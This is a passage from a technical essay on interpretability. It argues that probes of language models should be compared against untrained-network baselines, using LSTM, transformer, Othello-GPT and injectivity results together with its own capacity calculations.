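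The original results suggest that the pooling explains the scores. Conneau and colleagues tested the LSTM untrained and after seven kinds of training. All eight scores lay between 49.6 and 55.6 per cent with the last state, and seven of the eight lay between 73.2 and 73.6 per cent with max pooling. Such different encoders are unlikely to have learned almost exactly the same ability, or to have inherited it from the architecture.

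Max pooling can introduce an artefact when it includes padding, the zeros that software usually adds to make the sentences in a batch equally long. The zeros replace any negative values in the pooled vectors of padded sentences. Wieting and Kiela found that this raised scores on some classification tasks when the software sorted sentences by length before batching them. In a set of customer reviews, it affected 59 per cent of the sentences, and 82 per cent of those belonged to the same class, so a probe could partly predict the class from the effect of padding.

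The tests covered five classification tasks but not the intruder task, so padding is only a possible explanation. Until someone reruns the original experiment without padding, the 73 per cent is weak evidence that untrained LSTMs have any special ability.

### Training can make words harder to recover

The word-content task gives numbers for an effect that Zhang and Bowman also observed. Conneau and colleagues obtained the following accuracies, in per cent, for identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained:

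| Training of the LSTM | Last state | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 88.8 |
| Inference between sentences | 47.3 | 87.3 |
| English–French translation | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Skip-thought | 35.9 | 35.7 |
| Autoencoding | 23.3 | 17.5 |
| Producing parse trees | 14.0 | 10.3 |

Whether training appears to add or remove word information depends on which vector the probe receives. Every kind of training lowered the score with max pooling, but translation training raised it by 12 points with the last state. A translation model without attention must pass everything its decoder needs through one vector, so it benefits from keeping early words until the end. This is compatible with the capacity theorems, under which training can move memory from recent inputs to older ones.

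During translation training, the word content score rose from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next. The max-pooled encoder still ended far below its untrained score, so most of its loss must have occurred early in training.

The autoencoder again has a low score even though its task is to reproduce every word. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it may store word identity in a complex way that their probe cannot easily read.

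Illium and colleagues concluded from recall experiments on small networks that Jaeger's upper bound still holds after training. Stacked networks fell slightly short of it, losing about one step of memory for each additional layer. LSTMs did worse than simple recurrent networks of the same size, which the researchers attribute to slower training.

### Predicting brain activity

Memory of earlier words might also help an untrained network predict how the human brain responds to language. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, used brain scans of 51 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They fed the text to several language models and fitted ridge regressions from the models' activations to the signal at each point in the brain. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and measured signals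 in parts of the recording not used for the fit.

In the most responsive quarter of the brain, untrained LSTMs scored about 0.063 on average. Random word embeddings, which give each word the same vector regardless of context, did equally well. Untrained four-layer transformers scored 0.007 to 0.016 lower than the four-layer LSTM.

Pasquiou and colleagues think that the untrained models mostly capture how similarly the brain responds when a word is repeated. If "the" always produces the same vector, a regression can learn the typical response to "the" and apply it elsewhere in the story. Context makes this harder because it changes the vector from one occurrence to the next. On this account, the untrained LSTM succeeds because it preserves the current word well, and its traces of earlier words contribute nothing measurable.

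But the experiment could hardly have detected such a contribution. The regression received the LSTM's embedding layer along with its hidden states, so it could match the random embeddings by ignoring the hidden states. The audiobook also has nearly three words per second, so a memory of three to five words covers only one to two seconds. The scanner took one image every two seconds, and the blood-flow response it measures lasts more than ten seconds. To allow for this slow response, the researchers spread each word's activation over the following seconds, which gave even the random embeddings a mixture of recent words.

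Training did make context useful. It raised the LSTM's score by 0.031 but the static word embeddings' score by only 0.015, and the trained LSTM did better than the trained embeddings in the brain's core language regions.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have repeated the neighbour-word test in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work uses random recurrent networks as language models, with a trained readout that predicts the next word.

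Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues fitted such readouts on about 100 million words in *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale* (2025). Their networks had between 1,024 and 65,536 tanh units, sparse random connections and a spectral radius of 0.99. Each unit also kept a random share of its previous value, which gave the network a range of time scales. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model had to assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

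The largest echo state network chose correctly in 60.5 per cent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50. A transformer trained on the same text scored 58.7 per cent, and a trained LSTM with only 512 units scored 67.8. Making the random network 64 times wider raised its score by 4.3 points. All models went through the text only once, which may have put the transformer at a disadvantage.

*Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (Köster and Uchida, 2025) compares models that predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. With roughly 155,000 trainable parameters each, a random recurrent network with a linear readout had a test loss of 2.01, and a transformer had a test loss of 1.67 (lower is better). A readout that adjusted its weights to the current state reduced the random network's loss to 1.73. The recurrent weights remained random, so the improvement came from the readout.

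Neither study shows which past words the state contains, because a language model can predict well from the last few words alone, and a network with a long memory can still predict badly.

Recent probes of recurrent models have mostly used trained Mamba models. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), a sentiment probe scored 79.0 per cent on the final state and 84.4 per cent on an average over all positions. The older LSTM work found a similar gap between the last state and pooling. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* reports that reconstructions of a text from the model's state became much less accurate as the text grew from 4 to 256 tokens. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) used lists of people and their professions. Probes recovered a profession from the recurrent state more accurately, and in earlier layers, when the input had flagged the entry as important. An untrained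 Mamba would be a useful comparison because it has not learned to prioritise flagged entries.

Several of the predictions remain untested because the LSTM experiments did not measure position at each step, fading counts of repeated tokens or products of two inputs. They also did not vary the forget-gate bias, which should greatly change how long an untrained LSTM retains a word. A direct test would be to feed random tokens to Zhang and Bowman's untrained network and fit a linear probe for each lag. If the linear approximation is right, the accuracies should be close to those calculated earlier for 1,000 tokens, or somewhat lower if the probe is trained on few examples of each token.

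## Untrained transformers, where the recurrent theory applies only in part

An untrained transformer roughly averages the tokens of a text, so a linear probe can often detect which tokens have occurred so far but has much more trouble recovering their order. In a random recurrent network, each step moves an old input to a new direction of the state, so the state encodes order without training. Numbers below without a citation are new calculations.

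### Attention with random weights

A transformer keeps one vector per token, and each layer updates all of these vectors at once, rather than passing a state from one step to the next. In a causal transformer, the type that generates text, the vector at position t can depend only on positions 1 to t. A probe usually receives the vector at one position after a chosen layer.

Information moves between positions only through attention. From the vector at each position n, an attention head computes a query q_n, a key k_n and a value v_n by multiplying it with three weight matrices. The head's output at position t is a weighted average of the values:

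o_t = Σ_{n≤t} a_{tn} v_n, with a_{tn} proportional to exp(q_t · k_n / √h)

Here h is the length of the query, and the weights a_{tn} sum to 1. Several heads run in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs. The layer adds the result to the vector already at position t. A small neural network then processes each position separately. At several points, layer normalization rescales each vector to a standard size.

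Random weights make the attention weights nearly equal. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, derived the size of the exponent for a network 768 entries wide with 12 heads and weights of standard deviation 0.02, as in GPT. Its variance is 0.0079, so a typical attention weight lies within about 9 per cent of 1/t. If x_n is the normalized vector at position n, the attention output is approximately

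o_t ≈ M (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_t) / t

where M is a fixed random matrix.

The recurrent theory's upper limit of N on total memory capacity still holds. Its proof requires only uncorrelated inputs and a state with N entries, so it also covers the vector at one position of a transformer. The average reaches this limit if the embeddings have N independent entries, because a linear readout of o_t then recovers each of the t embeddings with an R² of 1/t, and the sum over tokens and entries is N. The memory curve is flat, whereas in a linear recurrent network it falls with the lag.

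Token detection also follows the formula for Frady and colleagues' recurrent network without decay. A token that occurred once scores √(N/t) standard deviations above a random token that did not occur. At a width of N = 768, this lead is 6.2 after t = 20 tokens and 2.8 after 100. But an average lacks the rotation their network uses to track how long ago each token arrived.

Without position encodings, a single attention layer completely loses the order of earlier tokens, whatever its weights. Swapping two earlier tokens only swaps two terms of a sum, so the output at the last position stays the same. If the 19 earlier tokens are all different and in random order, even the best possible nonlinear probe of the 20th position can identify the previous token with a probability of only 1 in 19.

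Adding a position vector p_n to each embedding does not by itself link tokens to their positions in the average. The average becomes the mean of the embeddings plus the mean of the position vectors, and the second mean is the same for every text of the same length. The link has to come from the small differences between attention weights, or from the nonlinear network that processes each token together with its position vector before the next layer averages again.

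In a causal transformer, a second layer brings back some order even without position encodings. The first layer has already averaged the prefix at every position, and the first token is part of all these averages while the latest token is part of only one. If we ignore the vectors that bypass attention, a token at position n reaches position t through both layers with a weight proportional to

1/√n + 1/√(n+1) + … + 1/√t

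The square roots come from layer normalization, which enlarges the later averages because they are smaller. At position 100, the tenth token has 0.75 times the weight of the first, the fiftieth 0.32 times and the ninety-ninth 0.01 times. The oldest tokens therefore have the most weight, which is the opposite of fading memory. The weights of neighbouring tokens in the middle of the text differ by less than 1 per cent of the first token's weight, so they still provide little signal for a probe of an exact lag.

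### Where position information comes from

Many transformers add a separate vector for each position to the token embeddings, so a probe can read position from the input before the first layer. Recovering position from such a model, trained or not, is therefore no evidence of learning. Other position encodings, such as ALiBi, only change the attention scores according to the distance between tokens and add nothing to the embeddings.

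Without position encoding, the attention output still carries information about position, because the causal mask (the rule that a position cannot use later ones) makes later positions average over more tokens. The average of t independent vectors has 1/t of the variance of one vector. In Chi and colleagues' setting, each entry of the attention output has variance 0.094/t, and they confirmed the 1/t law by simulation. For this result, the weights must have zero mean and finite variance but need not be Gaussian.

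A probe could estimate position from the vector's length. After one layer of this network, random variation in the length limits the estimate's accuracy to within about 2 positions at position 20, about 10 at position 100 and about 60 at position 400. In the untrained LSTM, the growing variance separated only the first three or four positions.

However, squaring and adding entries is nonlinear, so a linear probe cannot do it. If the embeddings average to zero, the mean attention output is zero at every position, and a linear probe for position performs at chance.

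A start token changes this because its share of the average is 1/t, which a linear readout can measure along the token's own direction. With 768 entries per embedding, the readout's random error corresponds to about 1 position at t = 10 but about 36 positions at t = 100. A constant shift in all the embeddings does not help in the same way, because its average is the same at every position. In a recurrent network, such a shift builds up over the first steps.

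The trace also depends on variety in the text. If every token is the same and there is no position encoding or start token, all positions have identical vectors in every layer, and no probe can tell them apart. Chi and colleagues assume that all tokens differ, and they list this as a limitation. Natural text lies between these two cases because some words repeat.

### Position probes on trained and untrained models

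The question arose from trained models. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained causal transformers of up to 1.3 billion parameters with and without position encodings. On a large mixed text collection, the largest model had a perplexity of 13.10 without encodings and 13.05 with learned ones (lower is better). They also trained a two-layer neural network on the states of each layer to predict which of 1,024 positions a token occupied. In the model without encodings, this probe did no better than chance on states from the first layer. Within four layers it could estimate position, and by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as for the model with learned encodings. Its predictions became less precise towards the end of the sequence.

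The trained model also relied on token order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen token, the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11.

Chi and colleagues asked how much of this needs training. They froze a 12-layer transformer at its random initialization, gave it random vectors instead of word embeddings, and trained a two-layer neural probe to predict positions in sequences of 512 steps. The probe's average error was below the 128 positions expected from always guessing the middle, and it shrank as they added layers. So at least part of what Haviv and colleagues describe as learned is available before training. It is unclear how much, because the two studies used different inputs, sequence lengths and models.

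Chi and colleagues also suggest why probes do poorly in the lowest layers. The variance of the first attention output is tiny at most positions (by the formula above, less than 0.001 from position 100 onwards), and differences between such small numbers are hard for a probe to learn by gradient descent. If they are right, the probe after Haviv and colleagues' first layer scored at chance because it was hard to fit, not because position information was absent. In a model that Chi and colleagues trained, the lowest layer still followed the 1/t law closely, while higher layers departed from it.

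In masked language models such as BERT, by contrast, each position can use the whole text, so every position averages the same number of tokens and the variance is the same everywhere. Haviv and colleagues trained such a model without position encodings, and its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 for versions with encodings.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, studied another effect of averaging. The averages at two nearby positions share most of their terms, so they point in similar directions. For random embeddings, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions s and t, with s < t, is about √(s/t). This is 0.97 for positions 19 and 20 and 0.50 for positions 5 and 20.

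To measure this, Zuo and colleagues compared each position with pairs of earlier ones and counted how often the closer of the two was also the more similar. A score of 0.5 means no pattern. They computed a similar score for the variance of each vector, to see how consistently it put the positions in order. The table shows both scores for six-layer models without position encodings, before and after they learned to reverse strings of digits:

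| | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, untrained | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity, trained | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Variance, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Variance, trained | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Both patterns are nearly perfect before training, and training weakens them in the upper layers. The similarity pattern largely disappeared when Zuo and colleagues initialized the weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.02. By Chi and colleagues' formula, this change makes the attention scores 100 times larger. A few tokens then dominate each average, and nearby positions no longer share most of their content. The claim that random attention averages the prefix therefore applies to the usual initializations.

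Zuo and colleagues also trained four-layer neural probes to predict position from the whole vector, its variance, or its cosine similarity to the vector at the last position. In untrained models, the probes that received the whole vector did worst. The researchers conclude that untrained models contain no fixed positional information, only relative information.

That conclusion seems too strong. The variance is a function of the vector, and it orders the positions well in the same kind of model. The probes more likely failed because they were trained only on the digits 5 to 9 and tested only on 0 to 4. Random embeddings of different digits point in unrelated directions, so a probe that had learned to measure length along the training digits' directions would fail on the new digits. The probe based on cosine similarity also had an advantage because its input included information from a second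 position.

None of the three groups based its position results on a linear probe, so the prediction that a linear probe should fail without a start token or a position encoding remains untested.

### Previous tokens and grammar

The experiment closest to a memory curve for transformers is in *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (Ri and Tsuruoka, 2022). Ri and Tsuruoka generated 100,000 sequences of 15 to 25 random integers, drawn from a vocabulary of 100, and trained one linear classifier for each distance from a target token. For causal encoders, the target was the last token, and the classifiers had to identify the tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 steps back. The encoders were three-layer LSTMs and transformers, some trained on natural or artificial languages and others left with random weights. Because the test tokens were random, a classifier could not infer one from its neighbours.

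Encoders trained to predict independent random tokens tended to retain less about the context than encoders with random weights. The context is useless for predicting such tokens, and Ri and Tsuruoka think the encoders learned to discard it. Encoders trained on natural language retained the last two or three tokens well and more distant ones to a modest degree.

The averaging argument gives a baseline for this test. Suppose that a readout recovers exactly how often each integer occurred among 19 earlier tokens, but nothing about their order. The best guess for the previous token is then the most frequent integer, which is correct in about 10 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for blind guessing. Only accuracy clearly above 10 per cent would show that the state contains information about order.

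For natural text, the main evidence comes from *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (2023) by Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues. They probed two multilingual masked models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, for the case, gender, number or tense of a given word in a sentence. There were 247 tasks in 42 languages, with 2,000 training sentences each, and the probe was a small neural network. They repeated the tests with random weights, either throughout the model or in every layer except the embeddings. Average accuracy in per cent was:

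| | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Random weights throughout | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Trained model | 90.4 | 91.8 |

Probes of the random models were much more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label, but nearly all of this advantage came from the identity of the word itself. Probes of their embedding layer alone were just as accurate. Hiding neighbouring words or shuffling the whole sentence changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Acs and colleagues conclude that word identity matters most and word order "almost not at all".

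The scale of the random weights can explain this. BERT normalizes its embeddings before the first layer, so each entry of a word's own vector starts with a variance of 1. With weights of standard deviation 0.02, the attention output for a 20-token sentence has a variance of only about 0.005. After the first layer, a particular neighbouring token scores 0.4 standard deviations above a random candidate. Later layers add to this weak signal, but a probe with 2,000 training sentences has little chance of finding it among so many possible words.

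In the GPT-style network of Chi and colleagues, by contrast, the attention output at position 20 has about twelve times the variance of the token's own vector, because the embeddings start with a variance of 0.0004 and normalization enlarges them only on the way into attention. Untrained transformers can therefore differ greatly in how much context a probe can read, depending on the placement of layer normalization and the size of the initial embeddings.

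Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs gained much more from context, but most of that gain disappeared when the probes were trained on little data. The BERT result shows that these probes did not use the context, but the states may still contain information about it.

In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) measured how compactly BERT's states encode grammar by projecting them onto fewer and fewer dimensions and training a neural probe on each projection. In the first layer of trained BERT, 5 dimensions were enough to come within 5 points of the best part-of-speech accuracy. The untrained model needed 14, and its best accuracy was considerably lower. This is consistent with a probe that relies on word identity. Random embeddings do not group nouns together, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately, and distinguishing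 many words takes more dimensions than distinguishing a few categories.

### Board positions in Othello

The board game Othello provides a history-dependent target with an exact answer. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue a list of moves with a legal move. Each token names the square where a player puts a disc. They then used probes to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, black or white. The correct classification depends on the whole game so far, because a move can flip the colour of discs already on the board.

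The table gives error rates in per cent for the layer with the lowest error:

| Model | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47 per cent. A linear probe of the random network has an error of 27 per cent, and training the network on random legal games lowers this by only about 6 points. Judged by linear probes alone, Othello-GPT seems to have learned little about the board.

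The averaging argument explains the random network's score. Players never use the same square twice and discs stay where they are placed, so the set of past moves determines which squares are occupied, regardless of their order. Li and colleagues note that occupancy is a linear function of the input. There are only 60 possible moves and the state has 512 entries, so a linear readout can easily separate the moves. A probe that detected every occupied square but guessed each disc's colour at random would have an error of 23.5 per cent, and the random network comes close to this value with both kinds of probe. Determining the colours requires the order of the moves and the rules of the game, and a neural probe can recover them well only from the trained networks' states.

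Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe of the network trained on random legal games reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75 per cent with the original labels on the same hidden states. Because players take turns, converting one set of labels into the other requires combining the colour with whether the move number is odd or even, which a linear probe cannot do.

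Their linear probes of a randomly initialized model scored only 34 to 37 per cent, roughly what guessing among three labels would give. Labelling every square "empty" should be right about half the time, because relabelling the colours does not affect which squares are empty. The low figure therefore probably reflects how the researchers fitted or scored that probe, and Li and colleagues' error rates are the more plausible baseline.

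### Injectivity and practical recovery

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict much of this. It proves that a causal transformer with random weights almost surely maps different texts to different final states. If so, the vector at the last position determines the entire text, including its order.

The proof resembles the earlier argument that random recurrent weights almost always give full rank. Take two different texts and consider the squared distance between their final states as a function of all the model's weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough (real-analytic, which includes tanh and GELU), so is this function. It is then zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. The first case is ruled out if at least one choice of weights gives the two texts different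 final states. If the texts differ in the last token, weights that pass the last embedding straight through do this. If they differ earlier, an attention head can put almost all its attention on the first position where they differ. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts, so with probability one, all of them have different final states. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent preserves this property.

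*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the statement to the final position's state at every layer.

The theorem applies to untrained models, with some qualifications. It assumes that all weights come from a distribution with a density, but many initialization schemes set the biases to exactly zero. The same argument should work with the biases held fixed. Position encodings matter more. Without them or a start token, a word repeated twice and the same word repeated ten times produce identical final states for every choice of weights. The same is true with encodings that only change the attention scores, because a weighted average of identical values doesn't depend on the attention weights.

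The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 1,024 allow about 2^16,000 texts, while a state with 768 entries of 16 bits each can take at most 2^12,288 values, so some texts must share a state after rounding. Such collisions may never occur in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of real texts in six trained language models and found none.

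Nikolaou and colleagues also present SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs the text exactly. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed state at the first position, then repeats this for each later token. In a test on trained GPT-2 with 100 texts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token. But the algorithm needs the model's weights and the states at all positions. Each state strongly encodes the token at its own position, so the test provides little evidence about what a single state retains of earlier tokens. They leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work.

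Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, attempted that harder task with trained decoders. An eight-layer transformer with states of 512 entries read 512 tokens of web text. A second network, usually of the same size, then learned to reproduce all 512 tokens from the final state. The second network got 4.67 per cent of the tokens right when the first transformer was untrained, and 5.01 per cent when the first had been trained to predict the next token. The 4.67 per cent may mostly reflect guesses of common tokens, since a different untrained architecture gave the same figure.

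The theorem and this experiment are compatible, because different texts can have different states even when the differences are too small or too irregular for a decoder to use. The same gap between what a state contains and what a readout can recover separated theoretical from measured capacity in recurrent networks. The gap is wider here, since Badger's decoder was a full transformer rather than a linear probe. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct in exact arithmetic, but it is equally true of nearly every random network with suitable position encodings, so it cannot be used to tell whether a model has learned to keep its context.

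A decoder can recover much more from a transformer trained for the right objective. When Badger trained a transformer and its decoder together to reproduce the input, the decoder recovered 95.4 per cent of 256 tokens from a single state of the same width.

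## Using an untrained network as a baseline

Suppose a linear probe on a language model's hidden state detects with 98 per cent accuracy whether the word "not" was among the last three tokens. An untrained network can give the same score, so the score alone doesn't show that the model has learned to track negation. A probe result is evidence of learning only if the same probe, trained on the same data, decodes the property better from the trained model's state than from an untrained model's state or from the recent tokens themselves.

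### A property of the last three tokens

The 98 per cent comes from a new calculation for the 500-unit linear network that served earlier to explain token identification. It rotates its state and halves it at every step, and its vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. A readout can compute a score for "not" at each of lags 0, 1 and 2, scale each score so that an occurrence of "not" adds 1, and sum them. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of

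√((1 + 4 + 16) / 375) ≈ 0.24

so a threshold of ½ lies about 2.1 standard deviations from either answer.

Now suppose the property is that at least one of the last three tokens was one of 50 negative words. The noise of the 50 scores adds up, and the best readout of this kind is right only about two thirds of the time on a test set where half the cases have the property. A neural-network probe could score about 99 per cent by identifying the three tokens, with accuracies of 100, 100 and 93 per cent, and learning from its training labels which words are negative. The recurrent network would supply only a memory of the tokens, and the probe would learn everything about negation from its own training.

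Four comparisons help to separate this case from a learned representation:

| Comparison | Memory plus a probe that learns the mapping | Learned representation |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on the last three tokens, without the network | Matches the trained model | Needs more examples to match it |
| Untrained networks of equal width, several seeds | Score about the same | All score lower |
| Negative word 0, 1 or 2 steps back | Accuracy falls with each step | Accuracy stays roughly level |
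| Few probe examples, or negative words missing from them | Large drop | Small drop |

In the raw-window comparison in the first row, a linear probe on one-hot codes for the three tokens can learn the 50-word property perfectly, since it only has to add up weights. No network can contain more information about such a property than the window does, so a trained model can only make it easier to read. The comparison should also be run with the model's own trained embeddings in place of the one-hot codes. If a probe on those embeddings does as well as one on the hidden state, the model may have learned to group negative words, but its recurrent or attention layers need not have learned anything about negation.

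The last row works for the same reason as Zhang and Bowman's tests that used less probe data. With random codes, a probe must learn a separate weight for each negative word at each lag, 150 in all. If training has given negative words similar codes, examples of some of them will help the probe recognize the rest.

### Recent examples of baselines

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes of language models with classifiers that receive short sequences of characters or words, 14 surface statistics such as text length, or the average input embedding. The average embedding would be too weak a baseline for the negation example because it does not show which tokens came last. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, requires a test with randomized labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface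 differences.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) tested a network that designs molecules. Linear probes recovered drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained one. Standard chemical descriptors, without a network, gave 0.61. When the test molecules had core structures absent from the probe's training data, the descriptor score fell to 0.57 and the trained network came out slightly ahead. This lead is weak evidence of learned chemistry, because the untrained network had matched the trained one on the easier test and the paper did not test it on the harder one. The paper also used only one random initialization. Training clearly had an effect, since only the trained network could generate good molecules, but these probes could not detect it.

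*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test with many initializations. After probing B untrained copies of the model, the researcher computes

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

When a trained network is compared with 20 untrained copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. In a test with 100 untrained copies of BERT, every trained layer beat chance on sentiment, but none differed significantly from the untrained copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the untrained copies.

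The paper also lists other baselines, such as resetting one block of the model, using a partly trained checkpoint, or randomly rotating the hidden states. These test different things, and rotation is useless for a linear probe, which can undo it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorizing words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

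For tagging, they compared the two LSTM layers of ELMo with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word embeddings. The table gives percentages:

| State | Linear probe: real task | Linear probe: selectivity | Neural probe: real task | Neural probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

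The untrained LSTM nearly matches ELMo on the real task, but probes trained on it rely more on word identity. With the neural probe, control accuracy on the untrained states is 95.5 per cent, so a high score on the real task is weak evidence about the network. Shrinking the probe helps. On ELMo's first layer, cutting the neural probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

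Selectivity can also rise because a layer makes words harder to identify. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and 6.0 on the control task. The second layer is therefore more selective, even though the probe tags slightly less accurately from it. Hewitt and Liang's control depends only on the current word. For the negation example, the probe could instead predict a random label assigned to the word two steps back, which would measure how easily it can exploit memory at that lag.

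### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In their online version, the sender transmits a small first portion at full cost. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next portion. With K possible labels and t_1 examples in the first portion, the total is

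t_1 log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label), summed over all later examples

where p is the probability the current probe gives to the correct label. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code, so the measure combines the results for different amounts of data into one number.

Voita and Titov compared the trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained embeddings but had random orthonormal matrices in the layers above. The table shows first-layer accuracy in per cent, followed by the online code length in thousands of bits:

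| Task | Embeddings only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3; 462 | 95.7; 294 | 97.8; 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9; 1,149 | 77.6; 1,081 | 86.4; 570 |
| Semantic role | 81.1; 381 | 84.4; 365 | 91.9; 212 |

On parts of speech, the random layer is only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one, but its code is about 50 per cent longer. It still shortens the code relative to the embeddings by 62 per cent as much as the trained layer does, compared with only about a tenth as much on the other two tasks. Neighbouring words often determine a word's part of speech, so a memory of them should help most on that task.

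Code length was also less sensitive to the choice of probe. On the embedding layer, probes were often more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on the real tags. But the code for the random tags was longer in all ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried.

### Properties a model encodes but does not need

Even if the trained model beats all these baselines, it may not use the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of encoders, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Guessing the tense would give 50 per cent accuracy, but a probe reached 82.8 per cent on an LSTM encoder from this set and 82.9 per cent on the same encoder trained on equally many ordinary examples.

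Much of this came from pre-trained word embeddings. When the same kind of LSTM was trained on the full data starting from random embeddings, its score was 61.4 per cent, down from 82.5 with pre-trained ones. But tense could still be decoded above chance, and whether the training data varied in tense again made little difference.

In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task. Fading memory is a likely explanation, because training does not necessarily remove traces of input that the task doesn't require. Smaller encoders retained less information about the "c" but did the main task equally well.

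### Objections to the untrained baseline

One objection is that there is no single untrained score, because the score depends on the range of the initial weights and on the architecture. For the zero-bias LSTM with 500 units, the earlier approximation gives 66 per cent accuracy for the token at lag 3 when weights are within ±0.1, but about 32 per cent when they are within ±1/√N. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), a study of particle-detector data, reports that one architecture was already especially effective on one task before training, while another gained more from training.

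The right baseline depends on the claim. Researchers who want to find out what training changed should use an untrained network with the model's own initialization scheme. If they claim that only a trained network could produce the result, they should use a harder test and compare the trained network with the best random network from a range of weight scales.

Another objection is that training may lower a score by removing detail the model does not need. Zhang and Bowman's trained encoders were worse than untrained ones at identifying neighbouring words but better at tagging. A model that scores below the baseline may therefore still have learned something.

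Researchers most often use the baseline by subtracting its score from the trained network's. This helps because the architecture, the input and the probe's own learning contribute to both scores. A difference near zero is a useful warning, as it was for the molecule network, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. In Voita and Titov's experiment on semantic roles, the random layer provides 31 per cent of the trained layer's gain over the embeddings when measured by accuracy, 9 per cent by the online code, and 57 per cent by their other code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. The trained layer does better on all three measures, but the estimate of how much training added varies widely.

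Subtraction also assumes that the trained state still contains whatever the baseline contains. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the counterexample of a hypothetical state that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone does not determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so this state would score below plain word embeddings, even though it contains the part-of-speech information they lack.

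Their remedy is to give the probe the baseline B and the trained state x together:

score of a probe on (B, x) − score of a probe on (B, 0)

One probe receives the baseline B with the trained state, and another receives B with zeros, which only keep the input the same size. Comparing them shows what the trained state adds to B for that type of probe, though the larger input may require more training data. With word embeddings as B, this method measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in ELMo's second layer, compared with 0.16 under plain subtraction. The first layer rose only from 0.20 to 0.22, so much of the apparent loss between layers was information the embeddings already supplied. B could also be an untrained state or the last three tokens.

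### Changing the hidden state

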